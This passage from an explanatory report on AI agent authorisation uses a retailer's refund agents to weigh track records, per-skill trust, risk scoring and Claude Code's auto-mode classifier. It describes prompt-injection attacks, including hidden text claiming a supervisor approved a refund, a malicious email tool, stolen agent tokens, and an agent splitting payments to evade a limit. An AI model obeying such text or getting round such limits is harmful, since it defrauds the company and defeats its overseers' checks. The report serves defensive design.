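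Newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on models available in July. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with no additional safeguards, and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.

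Even a 0.09% success rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 59%. A refund agent has to read whatever customers send, so the retailer cannot easily limit the attempts.

### Other ways a good record can mislead

Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A support team that keeps the difficult complaints for its clerks will inflate its agent's record in the same way, even if nobody intends to.

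A tool can also behave well until people rely on it. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, a free package that let agents send email, was copying every message to its developer's server. The package impersonated a real one from the email company Postmark, which says the attacker "built trust over 15 versions" before adding the line of code that copied the emails.

The package's clean record of fifteen versions lasted only about two days, going by The Hacker News (2025), which reports that the developer uploaded it on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. Koi, by contrast, writes of a tool that can be legitimate "for months". The accounts also differ on how widely the package was used. Koi cites 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that about 300 organisations were using it, while The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total.

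Checking the agent's actions at a gateway would probably have missed this theft. The agent asked to send an ordinary email to the right person, and the tool then added the hidden recipient. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, recommends in *Zero risk isn't the job* letting an agent's environment contact only approved sites. That is a strong defence against most data theft, but these copies went out in the same emails as the originals. The retailer would have needed to pin the tool to a tested version, or compare the recipients in its mail logs with those the agent had requested.

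Losing a reputation may not deter such a developer, who can discard the package and publish another. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic study of markets for AI agents, identifies when reputation alone is not enough and shows how financial penalties can change the incentives. A retailer could apply this by requiring a deposit from outside suppliers of agents and tools.

Text that fools one instance of the refund agent will probably fool the other 499. If somebody posts such text online and 2,000 customers use it to claim $40 each, the retailer loses $80,000, although every payment is well below the agent's limit.

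Attackers gain more by stealing an identity that can do more. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot made by Salesloft, to take data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The requests Salesforce received carried the credentials of a chatbot its customers had approved. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the theft ran from at least 8 to 18 August and exploited no flaw in Salesforce. According to CyberScoop, Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

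The same thing can happen when agents check one another. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tested a team in which one agent validates the others' work. A compromised validator could skip the real review, but a separate authorisation check still blocked the action. The comparison used only one random seed, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

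Finally, people stop looking closely at an agent that is nearly always right. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many do so by reflex.

Each of these problems leaves different traces:

| Problem | What the retailer might find in its logs |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The agent opens an account unrelated to the complaint, perhaps after several failed calls |
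| A record earned on easy work | Most clean approvals are far below the agent's present limit |
| A tool that turns malicious | Recipients or payments that the agent never requested, starting after a tool update |
| A flaw shared by every instance | Many copies make the same unusual payment within hours, after reading similar text |
| A stolen identity | Valid tokens export records in bulk, or arrive from an unfamiliar network |
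| Inattentive reviewers | Approvals take a few seconds, and deliberately wrong test requests get through |

The failed calls deserve attention because, as David C notes, attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. In the case of the stolen identity, ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) describes large exports of support cases, accounts and user records. A chatbot that answers one visitor at a time should rarely need such large exports.

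### Trust for each skill

One alternative is to attach trust to a skill instead of an agent. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose four levels for each skill:

- **Shadow:** the agent drafts an action but never carries it out.
- **Assist:** a person approves each draft.
- **Autonomous-sampled:** the agent acts, and a person checks a sample.
- **Full:** the agent acts freely, and people audit the results later.

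A sales agent could then have full autonomy to judge which enquiries are worth pursuing, but permission only to draft contracts. Refunds above a threshold would need approval whatever the skill's level. Software could lower a skill's level after a serious failure, but only a person could raise it.

This limits the damage from a record earned on easy work, since success at one job no longer qualifies an agent for another. It also divides the evidence among the jobs. If the established agent's 750 clean approvals are split equally among five kinds of complaint, each kind has 150. Under the promotion test for refund agents, 150 approvals support unreviewed refunds of up to $100, while all 750 support refunds of up to $500.

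It is tempting to fill the gap by borrowing evidence from related skills. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study a formula for doing so. For two related skills, it becomes:

score = (n₁s₁ + βn₂s₂) / (n₁ + βn₂)

Here n₁ is the number of results on the skill in question, and s₁ is the share that were right. The same figures for the related skill are n₂ and s₂. The weight β, between 0 and 1, determines how much the related evidence counts.

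With β at 0.1, an agent that has made 100 address changes without an error but has never paid a refund gets a refund score of (0 + 0.1 × 100 × 1) / (0 + 0.1 × 100), which is 1. An agent that got 48 of 50 refunds right, and has no other record, scores 0.96, so the company would prefer the agent with no experience of refunds. Lowering β does not help, because β cancels out.

Xia and Wang showed that an attacker could exploit this with a single fabricated result on an easy skill. The ability lost by choosing the wrong agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their best defence was to ignore evidence from related skills when an agent had no direct evidence on the target task, but an agent can get around this by first doing the target task a few times. The retailer should use related evidence only to decide which agent to try out next, and promote an agent based on the number of refunds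 it has got right.

The benefit of separate scores also seems modest. Among 14 agents on a public benchmark, different agents were best at phone tasks, payments and music, but choosing agents by skill improved results only slightly. One overall score does about as well when agents are similar or when there is plenty of evidence about each one.

An agent's score for refunds, even if accurate, does not show whether a particular refund is justified. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that their check "gates the skill, not its payload". Their agents also share a set of files that software compiles partly from outside material, so one poisoned file could mislead every agent that reads it. The paper argues for a design but reports no tests of it.

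### Scoring the action

A company could instead judge each action by how much harm it might do. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), survey what they call the trust-authorization mismatch. An agent keeps the same permissions while its trustworthiness changes from moment to moment, depending on what it has just read. They propose scoring an action's risk from 0 to 1 as

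risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

An action's risk is the highest of its scores for confidentiality (how sensitive the data is), irreversibility (how hard the action is to undo) and scope (how far its effects could spread). Reading the whole customer table might score 0.9 for confidentiality, 0.1 for irreversibility because it changes nothing, and 0.2 for scope. Its risk is therefore 0.9. Averaging the scores would give 0.4, because the two low scores would offset the high one.

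The system then divides trust by risk. If the ratio is high, the agent acts alone. If it is moderate, a person decides, and if it is low, the system blocks the action. Trust is the product of five scores, which cover the reliability of the agent's sources, the model's certainty, its consistency, the tool to be used and the safety of what that tool may return. None of the scores measures the agent's track record.

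Shi and colleagues apply this to the Doubao AI Phone. In December 2025 users reported that WeChat and Alipay had frozen their accounts after the phone's agent tapped the screen at superhuman speed to grab tickets. The users had authorised the agent and its goal was harmless, so checking its identity would not have helped. Shi and colleagues calculate a ratio of (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.2, far below their threshold of 1.2, so their system would have stopped the agent.

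The result depends almost entirely on the score of 0.2 that Shi and colleagues assigned in hindsight for robotic behaviour. If they had assigned a 1, the ratio would have been 1.0. Anyone adopting the method has to choose these scores before knowing which actions will cause trouble.

Multiplying the scores also makes the system stricter than it looks. If all five scores are 0.9, trust is only 0.59, and the agent can act alone only when the risk is below about 0.49. Even with perfect trust, an action with a risk above 0.83 fails to reach the threshold. This limit is useful because no amount of trust lets an agent take the most dangerous actions unsupervised.

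### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for manual approval by default, but since 14 August 2026 new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When the classifier blocks a call, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

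To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
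|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed level.

Human review of every command would have added very little to the classifier, because testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to rarer and more substantial questions. A company may therefore get better human review by asking for it only on a few important decisions.

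The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer working on a real project, so 13.6% may understate how well people perform. The study also does not show how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but some of those denials may have been mistakes.

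Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less certainly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting.

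In the Trajectory Labs tests, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of OpenAI's Codex. With no successes in 720 attempts, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But the attempts came from 72 scenarios, and if repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the upper limit is closer to 4%.

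All these results come from Anthropic, which sells the product and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Even so, they are good evidence that an automatic check can spot dangerous commands better than a tired person can.

The retailer should not expect a similar check on refunds to reach 89%. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous, but a mistaken $40 refund differs from a correct one only in facts about the parcel that the request does not contain.

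### What a check on actions still needs from identity

If an agent attempted one harmful action a day and a classifier missed 11% of them, one would get through about every nine days. Model-based checks also add delay and computing cost to every call. They cost much less than a clerk's $2 review, but they are wasteful for the many calls that a simple rule could handle.

An agent's record is still useful after an action has passed such a check. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong refunds and holds back 2% of correct ones. If the new agent gets 5% of its refunds wrong, about 1.1% of those that pass are still wrong. For the established agent, which gets 0.5% wrong, about 0.1% of those that pass are wrong. If the clerk still catches 80% of the remaining errors, reviewing a $300 refund is worth the cost only when the error rate is above 0.83%, so the clerk should still review the new agent's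 $300 refunds but not the established agent's.

Harm can also build up over many steps that each look safe. Shi and colleagues give the example of a command that lists the files in a folder, which is harmless unless the next command deletes them. An agent misled by hidden text could read one extra customer's record with each complaint it handles. After 10,000 complaints it would have exposed 10,000 customers' records, though no single call would look alarming. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorisation for agents and name limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main unsolved problems.

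Such limits depend on identity because a running total has to be kept for a particular agent. Cleaning up after a compromise depends on identity too. When the Drift tokens were at risk, Salesloft told customers to reconnect the application, which cancelled the old tokens. Borah wants companies to have a tested way to revoke an agent's identity within seconds, and recommends measuring how long a stolen credential stays usable. Clinton cites a survey in which organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident caused by an insider, and an agent can do a great deal in that time.

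### Combining the two

The retailer can use the agent's maturity to set a ceiling on what it may do alone, then check every action beneath that ceiling. A good record raises the ceiling but never cancels a check, and a check can only make the result stricter. For a refund, the steps would be:

1. **Identify the agent.** The gateway verifies the token and looks up the agent's version and level.
2. **Apply the ceilings.** No agent may pay more than $500. The established agent may pay up to that amount alone, and the new agent may pay nothing alone.
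3. **Check the order.** It must belong to the customer who complained and be no more than 90 days old. The retailer must not have refunded it already, and the refund cannot exceed the price.
4. **Check the reason.** The agent must give one, and the company's own records must support it, such as the carrier's tracking data for a late parcel or a warehouse scan for a return. If they do not, a clerk decides.
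5. **Check the totals.** The payment system adds the refund to running totals for the customer and for all agents together, and holds it if either total is too high.

The fourth step applies David C's rule about privileges. Customers may request refunds but not grant them, so the text of a complaint can start a request but not serve as proof. This is stricter than using a classifier to flag suspicious text, and it does not depend on recognising an attack. It does add some review work, which costs $20 if ten of the day's 100 refunds have no supporting record.

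The fifth step limits the loss if the 2,000 customers who copied the text find a reason that passes the fourth step. If the agents normally pay $4,000 a day and the payment system stops them at $8,000, the retailer loses at most $8,000 that day instead of $80,000. The payment system has to track the total because AgentCore's session-history conditions cover only one session at a time.

OpenAI recommends the same approach and compares an agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so other systems limit how much any customer can receive.

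A fixed ceiling also protects the company when an agent becomes more capable. In November 2025 Anthropic moved its own incident-response agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. The agent found the cause of a fault, noticed that no engineer had arrived and, for the first time, asked another agent to write a repair. A person reviewed the code before it went into production, because the system required human review regardless of who had written the code. Clinton concludes that companies should not base limits on what they believe a model can currently do.

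### Three refund requests

The two agents now receive three requests. The first is for a $40 refund on a late parcel, and the carrier's data confirm the delay. The second is for a $4,000 refund on a faulty home cinema, which the customer has returned. The third is a question about when a parcel will arrive, but it includes hidden text stating that a supervisor has approved a $40 refund for late delivery. The carrier's data show that this parcel is on schedule.

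| Request | New agent | Established agent |
|---|---|---|
| $40, parcel late | Ask a clerk | Allow |
| $4,000, item returned | Block | Block |
| $40, prompted by hidden text | Ask a clerk | Ask a clerk |

The agent's record matters only for the ordinary $40 refund, which the established agent pays at once.

The $4,000 refund may well be legitimate, but it exceeds every agent's limit, so a manager has to pay it. An agent might try to get around the limit by making eight payments of $500. The third step would stop the agent after the first payment, because the retailer would already have refunded the order.

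The $40 refund prompted by hidden text passes almost every test. The agent's identity is genuine, the order belongs to the customer, and the amount is small. A system that relied on the established agent's 750 approvals would pay it, but the fourth step holds the payment because the carrier's data shows no delay. The clerk sees the request beside the tracking record, with a note that nothing supports the reason given. The note also helps with the new agent, since a clerk who approves its refunds all day might otherwise approve this one.

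Some fraud will still succeed. A customer who returns an empty box creates a genuine warehouse scan, which both the agent and the clerk would probably accept. The loss would be the price of one order, up to $500.

The attempt also belongs on the established agent's record, even though no money left the company, because the agent did what the hidden text told it to. An agent that obeys hidden instructions is usually suspended, but if every such attempt led to a suspension, an attacker could halt refunds during the January rush by sending variations of the text until the agent obeyed one. Since the check stopped this payment, the retailer can instead send all the agent's refunds to a clerk while its team finds out why the agent obeyed the text.
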